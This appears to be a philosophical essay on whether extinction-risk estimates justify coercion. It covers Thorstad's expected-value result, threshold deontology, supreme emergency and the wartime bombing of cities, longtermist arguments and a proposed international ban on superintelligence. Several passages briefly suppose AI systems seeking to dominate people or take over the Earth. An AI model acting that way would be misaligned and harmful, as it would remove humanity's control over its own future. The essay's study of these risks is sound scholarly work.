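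It is often unclear whether a guess about "doom" refers to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic outcome" within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify, so the result is not comparable to Hubinger's similar-sounding figure.

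When a hazard is described vaguely, it is hard to tell which restriction would help. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that if AI kills everyone by helping someone make a virus, the direct danger is the virus, and the relevant facts are biological. Someone might invent the same virus a little later without AI. Benthall, who supports AI regulation, concludes that there is a stronger case for public health institutions and rules against making such viruses by any means. This argument is weaker against the fear that AI systems would themselves try to dominate people, which Benthall treats as a separate question about how resilient human societies are.

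These criticisms show that the figures are unreliable, but not that the true risk is low. Selection probably pushes published estimates up, but the forecasters have a record of underestimating AI, so some estimates may be too low.

### Whether a measure would help or harm

None of the headline figures is an estimate of what a particular restriction would achieve, and whether it would do good or harm is often uncertain. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that a large asteroid could kill everyone, and that full protection would require a way to deflect one. Yet Ord, who takes the danger seriously, thinks research into deflection would be a mistake. He thinks armies and mining companies would probably use the technology too, and that the chance of their sending an asteroid towards the Earth is greater than the chance that scientists would need to deflect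 one.

Philosophers call ignorance about an act's distant effects cluelessness. In simple cases we have no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to treat the possibilities as cancelling out. Hilary Greaves has argued that in hard cases we have substantial reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

Suppose a restriction will either cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point or raise it by one point. If we assign a probability of 51 per cent to the cut and 49 per cent to the rise, the expected cut is 0.02 points, equivalent to saving 1.6 million of the eight billion people now alive. If we reverse the probabilities, the restriction leads to an expected loss of 1.6 million lives. Counting 10¹⁶ future people increases the expected gain or loss to two trillion lives, but does not help us decide which outcome is more likely.

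The effects of some measures are at least partly predictable. A law requiring laboratories to keep lethal viruses in sealed rooms could conceivably backfire, but there is direct evidence that sealed rooms prevent leaks. Effects are harder to predict for measures that change how states behave towards each other or that drive dangerous work into secrecy.

### Thorstad's result

Thorstad shows that a higher risk of extinction usually doesn't strengthen the argument from astronomical stakes for government action, even though there is more danger to remove. This holds even for someone who accepts expected value reasoning and counts future people equally.

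Let each century of human life have the value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r*.

The factor (1 − *r*) is the chance of surviving this century, and *v*/*r* is the expected value of this century and all later ones if we do. Now suppose that some measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the gain is

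*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk has dropped out. A 10 per cent cut has the same value whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent per century:

| | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving this century before the measure | 99% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving this century after it | 99.1% | 82% |
| Expected value if we survive this century | 100*v* | 5*v* |
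| Gain from the measure | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

When the risk of extinction is high, the same proportional cut saves more people this century, but humanity probably won't last long afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth *v* when the risk is 1 per cent, but only a twentieth of *v* when it is 20 per cent.

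The result implies that, if population stays the same, counting future people multiplies the benefit to this century by 1/*r*, which is a hundred at a risk of 1 per cent and five at a risk of 20 per cent. In Bostrom's estimate the multiplier was over a million. With eight billion people alive at a time and a constant risk of 20 per cent, his reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point is worth 400 lives instead of a hundred million. That is 40,000 years of life, far less than the eight billion years lost by confining everyone for a year.

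Thorstad checks whether other assumptions could still support the larger figure. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half of *v*. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5*v*. Without growth, a measure that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would be worth five ninths of *v*, and no government could promise such a measure. Faster growth produces enormous values when the risk is very low, but this does not support an argument for coercion based on the risk being high.

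### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis restores the astronomical value of reducing extinction risk. It holds that this risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through such a period when they first become able to destroy themselves.

Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, with risk *r* in each, and let *s* be the much lower risk per century after that. The value of a safe future is then *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, or about *v*/*s*. The gain from cutting this century's risk by *f* is

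*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than *v*. The rest is the added chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. With a risk of 20 per cent during the dangerous period, a 10 per cent cut this century is worth:

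| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

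Humanity could expect to last a billion more years, as in Bostrom's estimate, only if the later risk of extinction were about one in ten million per century. With two dangerous centuries, the 10 per cent cut would then be worth 160,000*v*. Such a low risk is a demanding assumption, because Ord's figure for natural risk alone is a thousand times higher.

Sagan and Ord hope that the risk of extinction will fall as humanity becomes wiser. Ord lists virtues that civilisation might acquire, such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how they would lower the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, a two-thousandfold fall. Political unity might increase a government's concern for saving people by much less than that. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people joined a world government, the new government would answer to at most twenty times as many people as the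 country's own, and so might care up to twenty times as much about saving them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. In Aschenbrenner's model, however, consumption causes the danger, whereas most pessimists fear technology, which would keep advancing. Safety research can also create risks, as with asteroid deflection. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, although every country has a reason to leave global safety to others.

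Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk in Ord's estimate. An AI able to take over the Earth could probably also reach Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are thousands of years away.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every risk. This route may be the most important for the ethics of coercion, because permanent control is one of the few mechanisms that could plausibly keep risk low for millions of years. It also raises the danger of permanent tyranny, as Bostrom's surveillance system did.

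The evidence for the time of perils therefore seems weak, but a defender of the astronomical argument doesn't need the hypothesis to be probable. A 1 per cent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in ten million would make the 10 per cent cut worth about 1,600*v*. This is a serious reply, and 1 per cent is not a Pascalian probability. But if the chance is one in a million, the same scenario contributes only 0.16*v*, and I know of no evidence that could decide between the two probabilities.

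### Acting on uncertain numbers

Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislature that declines to estimate a danger and passes no law acts as though the danger were small or the law useless. Karger also admitted that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. His argument supports stating estimates openly so that people can dispute them, but it does not establish how much a government may do based on those estimates.

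Some decisions can be settled even when estimates of the risk differ widely. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 960,000 expected lives among people now alive on the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, and 160 million on the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent. At $10 million per life, even the skeptics should accept a cost of up to $9.6 trillion, without counting future generations. This calculation is weakest in assuming that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, which neither group's estimate supports.

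The unreliability of these estimates may be a reason for precaution. Someone who thinks the two groups' estimates, 0.12 and 20 per cent, are equally likely to be right should act as though the risk were about 10 per cent, the average of the two. Extinction is also irreversible, while a government can usually lift a restriction. But averaging gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number, which rewards exaggeration. The argument from irreversibility also fails for measures that are themselves hard to undo, such as compulsory sterilisation.

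A rough estimate of the risk seems good enough to justify a donation, because donors who overestimate the risk lose their own money and others can give elsewhere. A restriction also binds people who think the risk is a hundred times smaller, and they may be right. So it is reasonable to ask its supporters for more, including evidence that the restriction works and an argument for it that holds up on low credible estimates as well as high ones.

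But that burden should not always fall on the state. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and regulators don't have to prove that it would kill anyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If a company's own safety researchers give its technology that chance of killing everyone, a government can reasonably ask the company for evidence of safety. Someone whom the police want to detain or keep under constant watch has usually imposed no such risk, and a guess that the world faces a 10 per cent risk gives very little reason to think that confining that person would lower it.

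## The bombing of German cities and the limits of rights

Someone who trusted every estimate of extinction risk might still object that locking up innocent people to reduce it violates their rights. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether such rights give way when enough is at stake. Philosophers who think rights can give way often cite Britain's decision in the Second World War to bomb German civilians in their homes.

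### Supreme emergency

After the fall of France in June 1940, Britain had no other great power on its side, and bombers were almost its only means of attacking Germany. German fighters shot the bombers down by day, and at night the crews could rarely find a factory or a railway yard. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Cities were easier to find, and the air force began bombing city centres deliberately in late 1940. In February 1942 the government made the morale of German civilians its main target. By the end of the war Allied bombing had killed between 300,000 and 600,000 German civilians, about 25,000 of them at Dresden in February 1945.

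The American philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that Britain could perhaps justify this policy at first, but not for most of the time it was in force. He holds that civilians have a right not to be attacked, which military advantage does not normally outweigh. A government may override that right only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill, when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Most defeats do not qualify, because nations usually survive them, but a Nazi victory would have meant the enslavement or murder of whole peoples. In 1940 and 1941 that victory seemed close, and Britain had few other ways to prevent it. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had begun to lose, Britain had other ways to win, and the danger was no longer imminent, even though the Nazis were as murderous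 as before.

Defenders of the later raids said that they would shorten the war and save more lives than they took. Walzer rejected this argument, so in his view a large number of lives is not enough to make a supreme emergency. In a later essay he wrote that the survival of a community and its deepest values must be at stake, and that he could imagine no greater loss "except for the destruction of humanity itself". Human extinction would therefore easily meet his condition of gravity. He also thought that leaders who override rights are still guilty of a wrong, even when they had to override them. He saw some acknowledgement of this in Britain's reluctance to honour Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers.

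British bombs killed only a few thousand Germans before 1942 and did little to weaken Germany, so the raids were least effective in the period when Walzer thought them most defensible. He described the decision as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil, and he did not require good odds. His two conditions therefore may not rule out coercion that has only a small chance of preventing extinction.

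Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the rule must be neutral, so that a country's enemies could use it too. In early 1945 German leaders could have described the Soviet advance as an imminent threat to their community's survival. The version that Coleman (2015) sets out in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* excludes them, because it lets only victims of aggression appeal to supreme emergency. But aggressors usually believe, or say, that they are victims. Coleman also denies that supreme emergencies need special rules, arguing that the standards for justifying any widespread violation of rights already cover them.

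Some just war theorists consider the immunity of civilians absolute, while others think it can be overridden in an extreme emergency, as Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Bellamy defends the absolute view in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*. The philosopher Brian Orend objects that this view amounts to letting justice be done though the heavens fall, and that nobody can reasonably expect a country facing destruction to comply. He considers such a case a moral tragedy, in which the country does wrong whatever it chooses.

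### Thresholds

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is probably the best-known modern defence of side constraints. In a footnote, he asked whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

Many later philosophers accept a view called threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and threshold deontologists add that this holds only until the harm to be averted passes some level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore compares the constraint to a dam, where water can rise without any effect downstream until it reaches the top and spills over. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, calls people who accept such thresholds moderates, to distinguish them from absolutists.

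Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is a thousand lives. On the simplest version, the number is fixed, and once a thousand lives are at stake only the consequences matter. You may then kill one person to save a thousand, but you may also kill 999 to save a thousand, which is hard to believe. A ratio avoids this result. If you must save a thousand people for each one you kill, you may kill 999 only if doing so saves at least 999,000. The ratio can also be lower for lesser wrongs, so that a lie takes much less to justify than torture does. But a ratio makes the view look like consequentialism with weights, in which a killing you commit counts a thousand times as much as a death you fail to prevent.

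The legal theorist Larry Alexander raised two well-known objections in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). The first is that any threshold seems arbitrary, because nothing important distinguishes 1,000 deaths from 999. The second is that, if the threshold is 1,000 and you could save 999 people only by killing a bystander, you may not do it, but you would be allowed to if one more person were in danger. You would therefore have a reason to push someone into danger so that you could kill the bystander and save all 1,000.

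A threshold deontologist can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between a heap and a few grains of sand, and that we often draw workable lines through vague matters. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it does less to address the incentive to add people to those in danger so that the threshold is reached. This incentive is especially troublesome when the people are hypothetical. Pushing a real person into danger is difficult and dangerous, but a government that wants to reach the threshold by counting future lives only has to assume that more people will live in the future.

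### What astronomical numbers do to a threshold

Suppose the constraint against killing no longer holds once a million lives are at stake. With 10¹⁶ future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the threshold. The table shows the reduction in risk needed to reach various thresholds.

| Threshold for killing one innocent person | Cut needed, counting 8 billion people now alive | Cut needed, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
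|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 million lives | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion lives | Certain extinction, certainly prevented | 1 in 1.25 million |

Raising the threshold helps little, as the bottom row shows. Someone who sets it at eight billion lives would refuse to kill one innocent person to save almost everybody on Earth. Yet if future people count, a cut in risk of about one in a million would meet even that threshold. Requiring a fixed ratio of lives saved to people killed does no better. At a million to one, a cut of one percentage point, worth 10¹⁴ lives, would permit killing a hundred million innocent people.

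One possible remedy is to count only the lives that an act will probably save, so that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction counts for nothing. But suppose a nuclear bomb hidden in a city of ten million has a one-in-five chance of exploding, and the police can find it only by holding an innocent witness overnight. Holding the witness will probably save nobody, yet hardly anyone would object. A lower cut-off, such as a 5 per cent chance of success, would allow the detention, but it brings back the problems with cut-offs seen in the case of Pascal's mugger. It would also exclude a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would save an expected 80 million people now alive. Still, the remedy is partly right, because the person in the cell loses their liberty for certain, and it seems fair to ask for more than a remote chance of a benefit in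 return.

Walzer's condition of imminence would exclude a danger that lies centuries away. The condition seems to matter mainly because alternatives may appear later, as they did when Britain gained allies, but sometimes waiting only removes them. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in thirty years, and only a project begun this year could deflect it, the danger would be remote but this year would be the last chance to act. Replacing "imminent danger" with "last chance to act" would cover the asteroid, but it would also allow Bostrom's argument that governments might have to build a surveillance system before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. Even the original condition would not exclude a danger that people expect this decade, as some AI researchers do.

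Another remedy is to count lives saved but not lives created. If humanity dies out next year, eight billion people die, but the 10¹⁶ who might have followed do not, because they never exist. On this view only the middle column of the table applies. A threshold deontologist can accept this and still think an empty future would be a terrible loss, by holding that only harm to someone can justify violating someone else's rights. I find this the most natural remedy, because thresholds are meant for rescues. It does not rule out all coercion, since cutting the risk of extinction by one in 8,000 would still reach the million-life threshold. It also still counts the deaths of future people who will exist anyway, such as those a leak of stored waste would kill in a thousand years.

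Suppose instead that the threshold rises with the number of people at stake, so that killing an innocent person requires saving at least one in a thousand of them. The size of the future then makes no difference, because a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves that fraction of the expected total, however large the total is. The rule therefore amounts to another minimum on the cut in risk. Oddly, it also makes your right not to be killed depend on how many strangers exist. If ten thousand people were in danger, killing you to save ten of them would meet the threshold, but if eight billion were in danger, killing you to save a million would not.

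The last remedy is to make some constraints absolute, so that no number of lives at stake can override them. As Orend describes, an absolutist must then let everyone die rather than kill or torture one person. Absolutists also have to say what to do about risk. Every court that sends people to prison will sometimes imprison an innocent person, so a ban on any risk of doing so would close the courts. An absolutist who accepts some risk needs a threshold of probability in place of a threshold of lives. Absolutism is easiest to accept for a short list of extreme wrongs, such as torture. That list would leave out most of the coercion that people propose against catastrophe, such as detention, surveillance and bans.

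### The clause about side constraints

Longtermists have an argument of their own from high stakes to what we ought to do, and critics often read it as a licence for coercion. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, begin from the claim that the options with the best prospects overall are usually those that are best for the far future. They recognise that this does not settle what we ought to do unless consequentialism is true. To close the gap they offer what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

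1. When a great deal of value is at stake, there are no serious side constraints, and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

A prerogative is a permission to favour your own life and projects over the general good. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in wartime people lose many ordinary prerogatives, such as living with their families or avoiding serious danger. Their main examples for the second premise are choices about where to give money and which career to follow. A donor who switches from funding malaria nets to funding pandemic research violates nobody's rights.

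The clause "there are no serious side-constraints" is therefore essential. The first premise applies only where there is no such constraint, so it has no bearing on whether a government may detain innocent people. Greaves and MacAskill say explicitly that the premise leaves room for absolute prohibitions, perhaps including one on torture. In a footnote they ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They think not, because something close to absolutism is much more plausible for constraints that serious, and because another option would almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without the violation.

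Astronomical numbers weaken the second of these reasons. Suppose that mass detention would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and a peaceful alternative would cut it by 0.99. Most people would call those results similar, but the difference is one in ten thousand, which with 10¹⁶ future people is worth a trillion expected lives. If a million lives are enough to override the constraint against detention, the peaceful alternative does not keep the constraint in force. So the footnote depends mainly on near-absolutism, which Greaves and MacAskill find plausible but do not defend at length. They also state the general idea more loosely in their conclusion than in the premise, writing that a plausible theory becomes more consequentialist in its results as the stakes rise. A reader who remembers only that sentence could easily miss the restriction.

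The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the first premise as extremely modest because even an absolutist can accept it. He was replying to Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others leaves us some choice about whom to help and does not require us to make things go best. Chappell imagines someone drowning while you rest a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. You would lose nothing by pressing it, and it would be indecent to refuse on the grounds that your own cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only the first button pressed will work, some people may think you are free to choose the arts. Nobody should think so if the lifesaving button would stop a genocide. Chappell adds that good people want to act well, not just do the minimum that duty requires. This seems right about donations, but wanting to do more than your duty does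 not justify locking up someone else.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, adapt the argument to institutions, including laws and public policies. In their version, when the stakes are very high, considerations other than consequences are "(largely) outweighed", and choices between institutions that affect the long-term future have very high stakes. They omit the clause about side constraints in Greaves and MacAskill's premise. Because of that clause, the original premise does not apply to a system of preventive detention that would slightly lower the risk of extinction, but on the institutional version the prisoners' rights would be largely outweighed.

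Schmidt and Barrett present the institutional version as a simple and powerful argument that many people find hard to accept, and they do not commit themselves to it. They support its first premise by observing that it often seems right to override rights in wars and natural disasters. That is true of commandeering a boat during a flood, but the flood ends and the owner gets the boat back, whereas an institution that protects the far future might have no end date. They also cite Nozick's footnote as evidence that even libertarians are somewhat sensitive to stakes, but this evidence is weak because Nozick declined to answer the question. They still give longtermists reasons to protect freedom, since free societies tend to be happier and are less likely to lock in mistaken values or fall under a lasting tyranny. Those reasons could fail in a particular case, so they cannot replace a side constraint.

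### Adding up small chances

The argument so far depends on adding up each future person's tiny chance of benefiting. Many philosophers who believe in rights deny that we may always do this.

In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Most people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers it annoys. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the case against a 2019 version of the stakes-sensitivity argument, which lacked the later clause about side constraints. That version relied on the principle that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant, so one ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, leaving Jones where he is has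 the better outcome. Relieving many people of a slightly milder pain is better than relieving one person of a severe pain, and a long chain of such steps leads from Jones's shocks to the annoyance of a spoiled match. If "better than" is transitive, a large enough audience outweighs Jones. Yet we ought to rescue him, or at least we may, so what we ought to do can differ from what is best however high the stakes are.

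The same chain does not show that we ought to leave Jones there, because "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive. Mogensen borrows a case from Frances Kamm and Johann Frick. A train is heading for five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push a woman into the train's path to save them, even if she would survive with terrible injuries. But suppose she is also the person the diverted train would kill. Then it is false that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, because the push is better for her and worse for nobody.

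Philosophers who compare claims one person at a time, without adding them up, are non-aggregationists. Those who add claims only when they are similar in seriousness are partial aggregationists. Either view changes the case for coercion. For someone with 40 years left to live, a cut in the risk of extinction is worth the following:

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected gain for each living person |
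|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 13 seconds of life |
| One thousandth of a percentage point | 3.5 hours |
| One percentage point | 5 months |

On these views, thirteen seconds of life cannot outweigh a year in a cell, however many people gain them. Counting future people makes little difference. Even if being born counts as a benefit of a hundred years of life, each possible person gains only about half a minute from the smallest reduction in risk, and we may not add up 10¹⁶ half-minutes. But five months is close enough to a year that a partial aggregationist might allow the numbers to count, and eight billion people would then easily outweigh one prisoner. So these views protect people from coercion that has a tiny chance of success, and protect them much less when the chance is substantial. That seems about right, and it does not require an arbitrary limit on the size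 of the future.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* develops the point within Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. She assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaint as we do and that their number is fixed, which sets aside the question of creating lives. In her central example, 100 million people each face a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease. We can either remove the risk with a cheap pill or cure Arthur, who already has the disease, but not both. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation. If we compare each person's prospects in advance, Arthur's claim to escape almost certain death is far stronger than anyone else's claim to escape a 0.005 per cent risk.

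Someone might object that about 5,000 of the 100 million will in fact die, and that their deaths matter as much as Arthur's. Curran replies that this objection works only if the risks are independent. Extinction would kill everybody or nobody, so if the 100 million share a single 0.005 per cent risk, there is a small chance that they all die but no outcome in which only 5,000 do. Each person's complaint about dying therefore still has to be discounted almost to nothing.

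Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, adapts an example from Frick that suggests why someone might consider people's prospects in advance. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails at random in 1 per cent of them, so 10,000 die, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The other always works against the disease but kills the carriers of a certain gene, and we know which 10,000 children carry it. The death tolls are equal, but the second vaccine seems much worse because it condemns particular children to certain death. Detaining particular people to reduce everyone's risk slightly has something in common with using the second vaccine.

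These views have difficulties of their own. Mogensen thinks nobody should believe that saving one identified patient takes priority over vaccinating a whole population when the vaccine would save billions, so he doubts that aggregation is the central issue. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight the Nazis, who could offer any other particular person only a tiny expected benefit but may well have been obliged to fight. Heikkinen replies that partial aggregationists do count small benefits unless a much graver claim competes with them. For instance, you should vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. This reply works better for voting than for fighting, since a soldier risks death.

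Curran tests her view with a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million. Surely a government may spend money on the volcano rather than on one patient, although the case has the same structure as the shared disease. She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A state that runs 2,000 such projects against independent dangers has about a 63 per cent chance of averting at least one disaster, and with 6,000 the chance is 95 per cent. If each measure had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction, a state would need about a hundred million of them to reach 63 per cent. She admits that this approach could justify useless projects if they were included in a successful programme. Applied to coercion, it would let a government defend pointless detentions as part of a sensible disaster plan.

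Her other suggestion is more useful for judging coercion. An earthquake-proof building has a small chance of saving lives this year because earthquakes are rare, but engineers know that such buildings work, and the chance grows over a century. The chance of steering the far future is small because nobody knows how to do it, and waiting does not raise the chance. Rules for sealed laboratories are like the building, while locking up a researcher because of what somebody else might eventually do with the research is like trying to steer the far future.

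Heikkinen concedes that anti-aggregative views give no reason to resist high stakes when the claims on each side are equal, as in killing one person to save thousands from death. The bombing of German cities could have been such a case if it had been the only way to save millions of people from murder. Any objection to killing the civilians would then have to rest on their rights as innocent people, which brings back the problem of the threshold.

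### The claims of people who do not exist yet

Mogensen's main objection to the 2019 argument is based on the non-identity problem. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people exist than would have otherwise. If we choose the worse policy, those who live under it cannot complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the better one.

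In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection that would make any child she conceives now blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life somewhat worse, though still well worth living. He agrees that it would be better to wait but doubts that she has to. She could choose the blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could choose no child if the only alternative were the sighted one. It therefore needs explaining why she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one, and Mogensen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. If she may make this choice once, she may presumably make it repeatedly, and with enough repetitions the total difference in value becomes arbitrarily large, so high stakes alone would not create an obligation.

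Mogensen explains this by saying that a reason can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, or require an act that would otherwise be optional. The chance to save a stranger at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But it doesn't require you to give up an afternoon of video games, whereas the promise does. He suggests that the value of creating a happy life can justify an act but never require one. That would explain why a couple may have a child even if doing so somewhat harms the environment, and why they don't have to have one. We can, however, be required not to create lives full of suffering.

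This view helps people who feel they are expected to do too much for the far future, but it may do little for people under coercion. A government that wants to detain someone only needs the detention to be permissible. If 10¹⁶ happy lives have enormous justifying strength, they might make it permissible without requiring it. Mogensen does not discuss such cases. He could hold that no reason of this kind justifies violating a right, but he would need to say so, because it does not follow from the distinction between justifying and requiring.

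Greaves and MacAskill think the non-identity reply proves too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and every climate policy changes who those people will be, but it would be absurd to conclude that governments have no duty to prevent the damage. This argument is strong where people will exist in any case and their lives could go better or worse, but weaker for extinction, because there would be no future people whose lives go badly.

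Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people have rights against us now, but weaker ones than ours. He calls them "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. If we choose trivial comforts today over preventing severe climate damage two thousand years from now, he argues, we wrong them when we make that choice, even if a later generation repairs the damage. But their present moral status is lower than ours, because we care about expected persons only because of the persons they will become. Once they exist, they will have the same status we have now.

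People now alive therefore take priority over future people when their interests are equally serious. In that case, Floris would spend money on feeding people who are starving today rather than on preventing the distant damage. But a future person's more serious interest can override a living person's less serious one, just as sparing an animal great pain can matter more than sparing a human being slight pain. A future person's life could outweigh a living person's freedom to travel or to run a risky experiment, but not a living person's life. The view therefore supports some restrictions on liberty, but not killing present people to save an equal number of future ones. Floris does not say how much weaker the future rights are or whether we may add them up, and both questions would matter a great deal with 10¹⁶ rights-holders.

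The account is also hard to apply to extinction. Floris argues only for a right to decent conditions if you exist, which is different from a right to exist. The status of expected persons depends on their being likely enough to exist, so the more probable extinction becomes, the weaker the case that they have any rights against us. If extinction were almost certain, the people with the clearest right to have it prevented would be those already alive.

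## An enforced international ban on superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, think that building it soon would probably kill everyone. They argue mainly that a ban would protect people who are already alive. But whether a ban looks justified depends heavily on one's moral theory, and on some theories astronomical stakes count against a ban.

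### The Time article and the draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in Time magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Under his proposal, states would shut down the biggest computing clusters and track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed members should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

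Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He answered that he meant a conventional attack on the data centre, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful violence. He admitted that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it never signed would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

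Four of the Institute's researchers later wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they need. Parties could freely carry out runs below 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

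The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. Every training run in the middle range would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train. Without this ban, limits on computing power would soon stop working, because better methods have been cutting the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ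 about 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring would be far narrower than Bostrom's surveillance of everyone on Earth, though still a heavy burden on those researchers. A footnote suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

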